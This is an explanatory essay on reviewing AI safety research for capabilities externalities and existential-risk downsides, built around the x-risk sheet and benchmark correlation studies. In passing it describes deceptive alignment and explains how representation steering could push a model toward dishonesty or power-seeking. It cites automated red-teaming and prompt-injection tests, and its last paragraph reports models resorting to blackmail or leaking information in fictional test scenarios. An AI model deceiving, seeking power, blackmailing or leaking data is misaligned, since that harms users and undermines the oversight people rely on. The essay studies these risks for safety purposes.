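# Reviewing AI safety research for the ways it could speed up AI capabilities or bring existential risk closer

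## The question reviewers ask and the form it comes from

Research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) safer can also do harm. A training method that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable, and a tool for finding a model's weaknesses can help attackers as well as defenders. Some researchers therefore argue against their own proposals, or a colleague's, to find such effects before anyone builds on the work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) puts this exercise in writing. Its appendix contains the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire that authors fill in about their own safety papers. Under item 10, "Red Teaming", they have to name "a way in which this hastens general capabilities or the onset of x-risks", where "this" is their own work.

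"X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but Hendrycks and Mazeika also count outcomes that people survive, such as a regime using AI to lock in its values permanently. They call item 10 a devil's advocate question, meant to make authors name the weaknesses and drawbacks of their own work. The wording helps because it asks for "a way" the paper could do harm, which presumes that one exists. An author asked only whether the paper could do harm might write "no" and move on. The wording doesn't always work, since Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves put "N/A" under item 10 on one of the five example sheets in their appendix.

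### Capabilities, externalities and alignment

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean things like a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its reasoning on typical problems and its skill at making a series of decisions in typical environments. They say "typical" because the no free lunch theorem rules out a learning method that beats all others across every possible task. They do not treat gains in capability as good or bad in themselves. Being knowledgeable and quick-witted doesn't make an agent honest or kind. A more capable model avoids mistakes more easily, but it also does damage more easily, whether on its own or when used by someone malicious.

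Progress in safety often comes with progress in general capabilities, which is a problem for safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain this with a chart that plots three models by a safety metric and by general capabilities. Suppose model A is an image classifier that is poor at anomaly detection, the ability to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. A researcher could improve the detection without changing the classifier's accuracy, which gives model B. She could also train a more accurate classifier and see detection improve along with it, which gives model C. The second route is easy to take because, among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also tend to be better at detecting anomalies.

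Models B and C may look equally good on the safety metric alone, but C also has extra general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a gain like this, when it is a side effect of work on a safety goal, a capabilities externality. Model B improves what they call the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how far safety has advanced relative to general capabilities, but C does not. Since more capability can help or hurt, we can't tell from the safety metric whether C is safer overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety research avoid such externalities altogether, a rule that other researchers dispute.

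The problem comes up most in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims or values their designers intend. Alignment doesn't settle whose aims those should be, so a perfectly aligned system could still serve someone with bad ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika define alignment by the hazards it addresses, such as dishonesty, power-seeking and hazardous goals. They list it with three other areas of safety research: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards) and systemic safety (reducing risks in the surroundings of AI, for instance through better cyberdefence). They meant the sheet for all four areas.

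### The fifteen items

Items 1 to 8 concern the work's long-term impact on advanced AI systems, and the first four require written answers. In item 1, the author explains how the work should reduce existential risk and, ideally, what would change their mind. Item 2 lists the hazards the work affects directly. Item 3 covers diffuse effects, such as a better safety culture or a lower cost of adding safety features. Hendrycks and Mazeika based this item on the study of accidents in complex industries, where analysts have largely given up looking for a single root cause. If every paper had to show a direct link to a particular catastrophe, useful work would fail the test. In item 4, the author describes a future in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life or, failing that, one in which it would be highly beneficial.

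Items 5 to 8 are boxes, and a tick in any of them counts somewhat against the work:

- Item 5 is for fragile results, which rest on strong theoretical assumptions, lack a demonstration on leading-edge models, or depend heavily on the settings of the experiment.
- Item 6 is for tasks at which no practical system could ever do much better than people. The worry is that a future human-level AI would make work on them redundant.
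- Item 7 is for methods that lean on hand-built features, expert supervision or human reliability.
- Item 8 is for methods that trade off strongly against intelligence, other capabilities or economic value. Companies in a race will tend to drop these unless regulation holds them to it.

Item 9 begins the sheet's section on the safety-capabilities balance. In it, the author argues that the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The simplest argument is that the work improves safety and leaves capabilities unchanged. In item 10, the same author argues the other side, and four more boxes follow.

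Item 11 covers whether the work makes progress on tasks that capabilities researchers already study. Hendrycks and Mazeika treat such progress as some evidence of an externality, though not decisive evidence. Item 12 covers whether the work advances any of a long list of goals, including prediction, efficiency, planning, reasoning and recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve AI systems). The list also includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", which much alignment work on chatbots aims to improve, so researchers doing that work can hardly leave the box unchecked.

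For item 13, the author considers whether general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts how well people do at the skill in question. People are the general intelligences we already have, so if clever people are reliably better at something, a model that gets better at it may well be getting more intelligent in general. This is a rough proxy, since skills may not cluster in models the way they do in people, and Hendrycks and Mazeika claim only "some evidence" for it. For item 14, the author considers whether the safety gain comes along with, or because of, an advance in other capabilities. A tick suggests that the externality is relatively large. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this against a paper because fast progress in machine learning has already given safety researchers plenty to work on, so they don't need to push capabilities further to study safety.

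Item 15 is for any remaining points, and on the example sheets Hendrycks and Mazeika mostly use it to explain why they did or did not tick a box.

Item 8 is in some tension with the boxes after it. A method that reduces capability gets a tick at item 8, one that adds capability gets ticks at items 11 to 14, and only something close to model B gets none. Adversarial training, which hardens a model by training it on deliberately distorted inputs, makes the model less accurate on normal ones. On its example sheet, that loss counts against the method at item 8 and in its favour at item 9.

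Perhaps for this reason, the sheet has no score or pass mark. According to a note at the top, individual answers "do not decisively imply relevance or irrelevance" to reducing existential risk. Readers therefore have to reach their own verdict, and critics could call the sheet a box-ticking exercise.

### Two questions joined by "or"

Item 10 covers two kinds of harm. An idea can speed up general capabilities, and it can also bring a catastrophe closer without making any model more capable.

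The specimen sheets contain a clear case of each. Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games for testing whether AI agents behave morally, involved modifying a widely used software library so that a language model would generate text faster. This contributed slightly to capabilities and posed no obvious danger. Neural Cleanse, a method for finding hidden backdoors in a neural network, does almost nothing to make models more capable, but if such tools became highly reliable, armed forces might trust AI more and be more willing to turn it into weapons. False reassurance can increase risk in a similar way. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will make systems seem safe and so lead companies to deploy them earlier. They reply that many companies had no credible safety effort to be reassured by, but accept that the field should guard against a false sense of security later on.

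Many authors treat speeding up AI capabilities as a route to existential risk. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), for example, states on its sheet that better reward modelling (teaching a system what people prefer) leads to more capable AI and so to earlier existential risk. This reasoning is sound if one thinks that powerful AI is dangerous by default and that time to prepare is short. But the link to existential risk is a separate claim, and an author can accept that a paper speeds up capabilities while denying that it makes a catastrophe more likely.

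The sheet covers capabilities in much more detail than other harms. Items 11 to 14 all follow up on capabilities, but no box follows up on weapons, repression or misplaced trust, so these may never come up if an author doesn't think of them under item 10. Read literally, the word "onset" also limits the question to harms that arrive sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word more loosely. One of their sample answers is that anomaly detection could help entrench totalitarian regimes, which makes a bad outcome more likely rather than earlier.

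Some of these harms fall under dual use, a term for anything that serves both a good purpose and a harmful one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the term for dangerous capabilities that also bring benefits, and proposes blocking the misuse while allowing the benefits. A developer who runs a model can try to do that by refusing some requests and answering others. Researchers who publish a method have much less control, since anyone who can read the paper can use the method.

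### Red-teaming an idea and red-teaming a model

In AI, "red-teaming" now usually means attacking a finished system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, for instance by designing inputs that bring out a model's worst behaviour. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the key concepts of red-teaming go back hundreds of years to warfare and religious settings. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025) keeps the broad sense, in which a red team also challenges conventional wisdom and looks for biases by taking an adversary's point of view.

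Item 10 belongs to that broader tradition. It applies to a research proposal, and the harm would come from what other people might later do with the result. The reviewer therefore often has nothing to test and has to argue for a forecast, such as that a paper will speed up capabilities. People evaluating a model can at least show a skeptic the output that worried them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that risks are not necessarily low when a red team testing a model finds none, and that the results depend on who is on the team and what instructions they have. This caution applies even more strongly to item 10, where the team is usually the paper's own authors, who know the work best and have the most reason to think well of it.

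### Who has used the sheet

Prize money encouraged this kind of analysis early on. The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences, offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for papers that adequately explained how they related to existential risk from AI. The organisers wanted these explanations to engage with existing arguments about the risk or with strategies for reducing it, and completing an x-risk sheet was one way to do that. Submissions closed on 30 September 2022.

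Completed sheets appeared in several papers over the next year and a half. *The Expertise Problem* included one that November. In 2023, so did *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* and *SuperHF*, which proposes a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Three more sheets are in papers that Hendrycks co-wrote: *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and steering a model's internal workings; *HarmBench* (2024), a test of attacks on models and of their refusals; and *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), on measuring hazardous knowledge and removing it. Other researchers have therefore used the form, but its inventors account for a good share of its known use, including the latest. No completed sheet from after March 2024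 is known, but this is weak evidence that authors have stopped filling them in, because sheets are easy to miss in appendices.

Funders have kept the idea behind the sheet more than the sheet itself. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, gives researchers free time on a cluster of 256 graphics processors. Its *New Project Approval Form*, as of November 2025, excludes work that improves general capabilities and work that improves safety only by improving those capabilities. This makes item 14 a requirement for using the cluster, and the form defines general capabilities in almost the same words as the 2022 paper. However, applicants do not have to fill in the sheet. The rule also affects few researchers, because CAIS's *Compute Cluster* page from September 2025 limits new outside applications to those with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

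The US National Science Foundation (NSF) once had a similar rule on a larger scale. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research* reports that its call for proposals excluded projects that raise safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance metrics. This is narrower than a ban on capabilities externalities, because it would allow a study of how models work inside even if the findings would help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme.

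Other reviewers leave this concern out or raise it in another form. The AI company Thinking Machines judges applications for its *Safety Research Grants* on relevance, feasibility, construct validity (whether a metric captures what it claims to measure), and simplicity and generality. None of these criteria covers the chance that a project speeds up capabilities. Simplicity and generality even favour methods that other people can easily adopt, which helps spread a safety technique and, just as much, its side effects.

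Conference checklists do cover misuse. The one reproduced in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of how training can lead a model to rely on misleading features, has an item on safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse or dual use. The authors answered that the item did not apply because their contribution was theoretical and posed no such risk. That is a fair answer to an item about releases, but Item 10 would also have had them consider whether a better theory of how training goes wrong might help someone train a stronger model.

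## How authors and reviewers find the downsides of a safety idea

Item 10 doesn't list harms to choose from, so the answers on completed sheets show what authors thought of unprompted. Most answers are a sentence or two long and name a single harm, which is all the item requires. Together, they describe six ways a safety paper could do damage.

### Making AI more capable

A safety technique may itself make models perform better. *The Expertise Problem* is the clearest example. It bases its concern about reward modelling on the remarkable improvement the technique has already brought to language generation. The paper also states that its work "does not directly advance capabilities on any applied tasks", but item 14 states that it may contribute to capability gains. Both answers can be true if the gains come later, when companies build better reward models into their systems.

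Gains can also come from uses the original authors didn't have in mind. Adversarial training lowers the accuracy of image classifiers, but Hendrycks and Mazeika note at item 10 that other researchers have used it to improve the overall performance of language models. They call this a one-off improvement with limited potential for more, and they leave the boxes at items 11 and 12 empty because the improvement was not part of the original paper. This way of counting is narrow, because the harm that worries reviewers usually comes from what other people do with a paper.

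Some researchers present it as a merit when a method improves both safety and general capabilities. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) reports that a model trained for safety scored higher than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on both safety and general tests. The authors relate this to the "AI-45° Law", the principle that safety and intelligence should rise together. A reviewer using the x-risk sheet would record the gain on general tests as a capabilities externality.

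A capabilities gain may also come from a by-product, like the faster text generation developed for Jiminy Cricket. The team only wanted it so they could finish their experiments in a reasonable time. It had nothing to do with moral behaviour, the paper's subject, so a reviewer who looked only at the main claims would miss it. Hendrycks and Mazeika note at item 15 that the marginal impact was low because other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

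One team tried to prevent such gains by editing its paper. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposes testing whether a model's predictions contradict each other, and its item 9 answer reads: "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." Readers can't check what the team removed. The item 10 answer also concerns future work on making AI systems meet the paper's criteria. Editing can't prevent that work, because a published test gives other researchers a target.

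### Wider use and less caution

A safety tool can make AI more dependable without making it smarter, and people may then trust it with more tasks. *HarmBench* says at item 10 that automated red-teaming tools could search for a model's failures on standard tasks as well as for weaknesses in its defences. Fixing those failures would make AI systems more reliable and give companies a stronger economic incentive to let them work autonomously. The authors think that how much the tools help prevent misuse currently outweighs any gain in general capabilities. Such tools have since been used on frontier models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that helped make GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

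The Neural Cleanse answer, about armed forces trusting AI more, belongs here too. So does the *SuperHF* answer, though it depends more on ease of use than on reliability. *SuperHF* suggests that RLHF may have stayed within large AI labs because it was difficult. An easier method could "over-democratise" alignment techniques, make advanced chatbots more usable, and add to the hype about them, which could speed up investment and research.

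A safety idea can also increase risk by reassuring people, who then worry less and move faster even if the AI hasn't improved. *Representation Engineering* is the only sheet that names this route, at item 10, and the worked example below returns to it. The consistency-checks paper comes close at item 15, where it warns that a model could be robustly consistent in its predictions and still be unsafe in other ways. Anyone who treated passing the paper's tests as proof of safety would be less careful than they should be.

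### Misuse and control

Publishing safety work can show people how to do harm. *The WMDP Benchmark* admits at item 10 that its questions on hazardous knowledge "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and says the questions went through an extensive process to reduce the sensitive information in them.

Betty Li Hou and Brian Patrick Green describe a more abstract form of misuse in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*. The paper argues that AI has to fit human values at four levels at once: individual, organisational, national and global. For example, a company's content-moderation system might increase its profits and comply with national law while harming individual users and people in other countries. Knowing how to align the levels also gives people some idea of how to set them against each other. Hou and Green write at item 10 that bad actors might use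 the framework to "sow conflicting alignments across various AIs", or to direct AI subtly towards "one very bad misalignment".

In one scenario, several AI systems each reliably pursue aims that are incompatible with the others' aims. In the other, AI ends up with a single, severely harmful aim. Hou and Green think that neither would depart much from how AI work already goes. They add at item 15 that malicious people know how to sow discord without their help.

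Hou and Green also warn, at item 3, of a harm that doesn't require a criminal: alignment methods which only bring a population into line with its government would empower oppressive autocracies. This is the sixth route, in which a tool for control strengthens whoever holds it, even when it works as its inventors intended. The Outlier Exposure sheet raises the same concern about anomaly detection, since a detector that flags unusual behaviour could also flag dissent. It also describes an unrelated route, in which better anomaly detection might improve active learning, where a model picks out the examples it would learn most from, and so raise general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there has been little crossover between the two fields.

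An author can miss this kind of harm while worrying about a closely related one. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), another paper with a completed sheet, is about estimating a video's effect on viewers' wellbeing from its content. Its authors fear that powerful AI systems could erode wellbeing by maximising stand-ins for it, such as engagement and watch time, and they hope that better measurement will help companies stop confusing satisfied preferences with wellbeing. But a company could also use a good model of viewers' feelings to find the distressing videos that keep people watching.

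### How authors answer their own objections

Authors often name a risk and then give a reason to discount it. On the Neural Cleanse sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika write that there would be strong incentives to weaponise AI even without reliable tools for finding backdoors. They also think the added risk of weaponisation is outweighed by the benefit of making it harder for an attacker to take control of an AI system. The replies about Jiminy Cricket and the multi-level framework discount the risk on the grounds that someone else already had the tool or the knowledge, so the paper adds little.

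These points are relevant, and some are probably right, but most are assertions without evidence that a reader could check. The Jiminy Cricket sheet doesn't name the other tools or compare their speed, and Hou and Green don't show what malicious governments know.

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote "N/A" at item 10 of the power-seeking sheet, so it contains no objection to answer. The theorem is about idealised decision problems, where under weak assumptions the best strategies tend to gain power and keep options open. At item 9 they say that it has no capabilities externalities. This may well be true, but item 10 also covers the onset of existential risk. A devil's advocate could have pointed out that a formal definition of power can help someone build an agent that seeks more power, as well as one that seeks less. Someone might want to do this because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika write in the same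 sheet, an AI that doesn't seek power is like an employee without ambition, who may be less desirable for certain jobs.

The route is weak because the theorem is far from a working system. An author could say so in one sentence, and readers would still learn more from that than from "N/A".

 

### From routes to a procedure

The six routes can serve as a checklist, so that a review depends less on what happens to occur to the author. For each route, a reviewer works through four steps:

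1. Name the actor, meaning the person or organisation whose behaviour would lead to the harm.
2. Write out the steps from the paper to the harm, so that readers can doubt each one separately.
3. Work out what the paper adds to what that actor already has.
4. Decide what evidence would show that the route is closed.

Step 3 is the easiest for reviewers to skip. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds the same gap in model red-teaming, where exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. Reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search, so readers can't tell how much the model added. Authors answering item 10 also tend to stop once they have named a harm.

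Step 4 differs most from route to route:

| Route | Who acts | What would suggest that the route is closed |
|---|---|---|
| The technique raises performance | Developers who adopt it | Models do no better on ordinary tests of ability with the technique than without it |
| A by-product raises performance | Anyone who reuses the code, data or tools | An equally good tool was already public, or the authors keep theirs private |
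| Greater reliability or ease of use invites wider deployment | Companies and armed forces | The flaw that the work fixes was not what held them back |
| Reassurance speeds up a race | AI developers and governments | The people who set the pace were not going slower because of this risk |
| The publication guides misuse | Criminals and hostile states | They get no further with the paper than with what is already public |
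| Control tools strengthen their holder | Governments and companies that run AI systems | The tool gives them no power over other people that they lack now |

Authors can run the test for the first route themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that researchers need to measure both safety and capabilities to establish that a safety measure reduces overall risk. Authors should also check whether gains in general capabilities alone could improve their safety metric. *Safetywashing* (2024), which is about presenting such gains as safety progress, reports that some benchmarks for robustness against attacks may be prone to this, while others seem to measure something distinct from capabilities. Benchmarks with a fixed set of attacks may be more susceptible than those whose attacks adapt to the model.

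A reviewer who finds no downside by one route has learned little about the others. *SuperHF* reports that its model averaged 34.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33.7% for a model trained with RLHF and 34.4% for Alpaca, one of the starting models. These differences are well within the margins of about 3.5 points, which is decent evidence that the technique did not raise general ability in these small models. But the paper's own concern was that an easier method would make chatbots more usable, which an exam doesn't measure. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers, it gave the SuperHF version of Alpaca a rating of 1527, against 1444 for the RLHF version and 1508 for plain Alpaca. GPT-4 is only a stand-in for real users, but its ratings show that a model can become more appealing without scoring higher on an exam.

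### A worked example: representation engineering

Andy Zou and his co-authors named one route at item 10 in *Representation Engineering*. Their method gives a language model prompts that should bring out a concept, such as honesty, to different degrees. They record the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and fit a linear model to find a direction in which the activity changes with the concept. To study power-seeking, for example, they tell the model to pretend to be "an ambitious, power-seeking" person and then "a docile, power-aversive" one. Once they have the direction, they can monitor the concept while the model works, or push the activity either way along the direction to change the model's behaviour.

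The route they named is reassurance. The paper shows that researchers can influence whether a model lies, so people worry less about deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to be aligned until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals. AI developers and countries then race harder. The early steps are plausible, since the authors claim on the sheet to have "traction" on what has historically been the most intractable way for an AI to go rogue. The last step is more doubtful, because it matters only if worry about deceptive alignment was slowing someone down. A reviewer would look for evidence of that in the reasons developers give for delaying a model.

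Zou and his co-authors think their technique does not raise performance "in any broad way", because it only nudges the behaviour of a fixed model. But they also report a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer questions truthfully. Hendrycks, one of the co-authors, had warned with Mazeika a year earlier that work on truthfulness can easily improve capabilities, because becoming more truthful can mean becoming more accurate as well as more honest. Nudging a fixed model may not teach it new facts, but the model is still more useful if it makes better use of what it knows. To rule out this downside, a reviewer would want to see how the nudged model does on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and how much of the TruthfulQA gain comes from honesty alone.

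The relevant by-product is the public code, which capabilities researchers could use to find out why a model fails. The appendix also includes prompts for applying the reading method to standard tests of common sense and reading comprehension. This work overlaps with capabilities research, but the overlap is probably small unless the method diagnoses failures better than existing tools do.

Organisations such as hospitals and schools might deploy a model more widely if someone could monitor it for lies, because they would trust it more. The paper's introduction gives some evidence against this route, since it describes growing use of language models in healthcare and education even though researchers know very little about how the models work inside. If that ignorance wasn't stopping these organisations, reducing it may not change much.

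Misuse is a more serious omission. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could use the method to push the model towards dishonesty or power-seeking as easily as away from them. The paper's prompts for its control experiments contrast a "power-seeking and immoral" character with a "power-aversive and moral" one, and swapping the two would steer the model towards the first. It is less clear how much the paper adds to what a misuser could already do. It cites earlier work that steered models by editing their internal activity, and someone with the weights can also retrain the model. However, the new method works without labelled examples, which reduces the effort. A fair test would compare how far the same person gets with the paper and with the earlier methods.

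Control tools could also strengthen a company or government that runs a model used by millions of people. The authors write under item 1 that they want to read and control an AI's "mind" and to give AI systems compassionate empathy. But the operator decides which traits to instill, and might prefer loyalty to itself. The paper also edits a harmless fact, the location of the Eiffel Tower, and a government could try the same thing on facts that embarrass it. Operators can already shape a model through training and instructions, so these tools may again add only modestly to their power. But no experiment on the model itself could rule out this risk, because it depends on who runs the system and who can inspect it.

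The procedure therefore adds five routes to the one on the sheet. The by-product and deployment routes look weak, and the authors could largely settle the performance route with a few more tests. Misuse and control deserve more attention because both follow from the method's appeal, which is that it can change a model's behavior from the inside with few resources.

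## The view that safety research should leave general capabilities unchanged

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to measure how every new method affects general performance, and ideally to show that it has no effect. Since extra capability can help or hurt, a safety gain is easier to judge when capability doesn't change.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also think safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. AI companies will keep making models more capable, and some safety properties will improve as a result. For example, pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before anyone adapts it to a task, makes models both more accurate and more robust. If a safety researcher makes models safer through better pretraining, that improvement would probably have happened anyway.

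Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that others are already building those models, and that safety researchers can wait and then use them. Meanwhile, many safety problems get little attention, unlike general capabilities. Supporters of the rule accept that the case for it would weaken if safety work became impossible without further capability gains.

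Another objection comes from research teams that want to build powerful AI before anyone else because they believe their own motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that a team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if it could, they think it might reduce risk more by spending the same resources on safety research.

The point about neglect also weakens the case for the rule somewhat. If capabilities research is so crowded that a safety researcher's deliberate help would hardly matter, her accidental help should hardly matter either. The rule therefore makes most sense for ideas that capabilities researchers wouldn't soon have found on their own. Critics go further and argue that the rule gives up too much useful safety work for too little delay in capabilities.

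### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

The rule applies an older idea called differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) argued that people can rarely stop a feasible and profitable technology for good, but can influence how fast different technologies develop and which come first. He said they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. For example, the world is safer if broad vaccines arrive before engineered viruses than if they arrive after.

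In AI, the equivalent would be a reliable lie detector for models that arrives before models become good at strategic deception. If a research project brings both forward by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same and everyone has less time to prepare.

Hendrycks and Mazeika adopt only part of Bostrom's advice. They don't call for slower capabilities research, and they warn against treating safety and capabilities researchers as opponents. They propose that other researchers advance capabilities while safety researchers work on tail risks, meaning unlikely outcomes that would do enormous damage. So a team could follow their rule fully while AI as a whole advanced as fast as ever.

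### Measuring both sides

To apply the test, researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety metric, such as the share of attacks a model withstands. They then measure the method's effect on correlates of general capability, which are scores that tend to rise as models become more capable, such as accuracy on ImageNet (a standard collection of labelled photographs) or points in Atari games. Comparing the two results lets them work out whether safety improved relative to capability.

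Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "safety-capabilities ratio" loosely, without giving a formula. A literal ratio would be hard to interpret because a point on an exam and a point on an attack test have no common unit. One alternative is to look at how the two scores usually change together.

In an invented example, an assistant resists 60% of attempts to trick it into revealing a password and scores 70% on a general knowledge exam. Across many ordinary models in this example, each extra point on the exam goes with 2.5 extra points of resistance. One team trains the assistant on examples of such tricks, while another gives it additional general training.

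| Version | Tricks resisted | Exam score | Gain expected from the exam score | Gain beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 60% | 70% | – | – |
| With practice on tricks | 75% | 70% | 0 points | 15 points |
| With more general training | 75% | 76% | 15 points | 0 points |

Both teams can report that resistance rose by 15 points. But general training raised the exam score by 6 points, and at 2.5 points of resistance per exam point, any equally capable model would have gained the same 15. Only the practice on tricks made the assistant safer than expected for its capabilities.

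Hendrycks and Mazeika's data on anomaly detection show the same pattern. When they plot detection performance against ImageNet accuracy, ordinary classifiers fall along a rising line, and some methods lift a classifier above that line while barely changing its accuracy. Supporters of the rule also point out that extending the line to 100% accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88%, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

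The result depends on which capabilities the researchers check. In the invented example, practice on tricks might have made the assistant better at planning, and the exam wouldn't show it. Researchers also need a reasonable number of comparable models to establish the trend, and a small team may not have them.

### Narrowing the safety goal

A researcher can often avoid a capabilities externality by choosing a narrower goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into three parts:

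- Accuracy is how often the model is right.
- Calibration is how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.
- Honesty is whether it says what it holds to be true.

Raising accuracy raises general capabilities, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also argue that because users prefer smarter models, a model that learns what users like in a summary or a piece of code may become smarter. They suggest instead modelling values that depend less on the task, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure.

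A survey that Hendrycks co-wrote applies this reasoning to several research areas. Research on making models averse to power should reduce capabilities if anything, because it takes options away from the model. In computer vision, hardly any of the methods for withstanding attacks improve accuracy on normal images. Ethics research is more delicate, because a model needs some ability to predict an action's consequences in order to judge the action by them. The survey recommends using the predictive ability that models already have rather than building more.

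The survey acknowledges that even honesty research might improve capabilities. A lie detector could uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, and developers could then use it to improve performance. The survey suggests that researchers might avoid this by studying how a model represents truth in general, without trying to extract particular facts. That may work, but the two seem hard to separate, since a tool that reveals what a model believes is useful to anyone who wants better answers from the model.

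### Testing whole benchmarks

A narrow goal helps only if the benchmark measures it. *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote with ten others, therefore examines benchmarks rather than methods. It investigates whether models that are better in general automatically score better on tests presented as measures of safety.

They began with 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score.

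The final step was to rank the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, then calculate the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Higher scores mean safer models on every safety benchmark.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
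|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

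For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS tracks general capability more closely than a typical capability benchmark tracks another. The paper suggests that this is because ETHICS tests moral knowledge, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave. It warns against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation, because it was hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study were strongly correlated with capability.

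The negative figures mean that the more capable models tended to behave worse on these tests or to know more that could do harm. This is evidence against smarter models being safer by default. The WMDP result was almost guaranteed, since hazardous knowledge is itself a kind of capability, but the sycophancy result is more surprising.

How closely a calibration measure tracks accuracy can depend heavily on its formula. A popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. For a model that is right with probability *p* whenever it states confidence *c*, the score is the average of (*p* − *c*)² plus the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both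 are perfectly calibrated, but they score 0.09 and 0.24 because their accuracy differs. In the paper's data on language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone.

A method can improve safety without improving capabilities even if the benchmark used to test it correlates highly with capabilities. Anomaly detection scores rise with accuracy, for example, yet anomaly detection is Hendrycks and Mazeika's favourite example of progress that doesn't depend on accuracy. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing methods on one fixed model. *Safetywashing* accepts this in principle but doubts that people will do it consistently. It points out that Google DeepMind reported gains on one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety result. That part has a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, and BBQ included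 it only as a contrast to the real bias questions.

### Newer measurements

Later studies support the warning about benchmarks but complicate the two-axis picture. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are towards dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet also had a high rating but did much better on safety. This fits the idea that a model's behaviour depends less on its capability than its knowledge does. However, user votes are a rougher guide to capability than a score built from 12 benchmarks.

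Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that one benchmark can look either closely tied to capability or almost independent of it, depending on which score is used. The benchmark, R-Judge, has a model read records of what AI agents did and decide which records are unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU. The headline score is also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

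The same team's first calculation of that 0.16 correlation used nine models and gave 0.85. This is a reason for caution about any correlation based on a handful of models, and to a lesser extent about those based on the 26 models in *Safetywashing*. In a separate test with fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leak information (knowledge had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding these behaviors). This is another reason not to leave safety to general progress.

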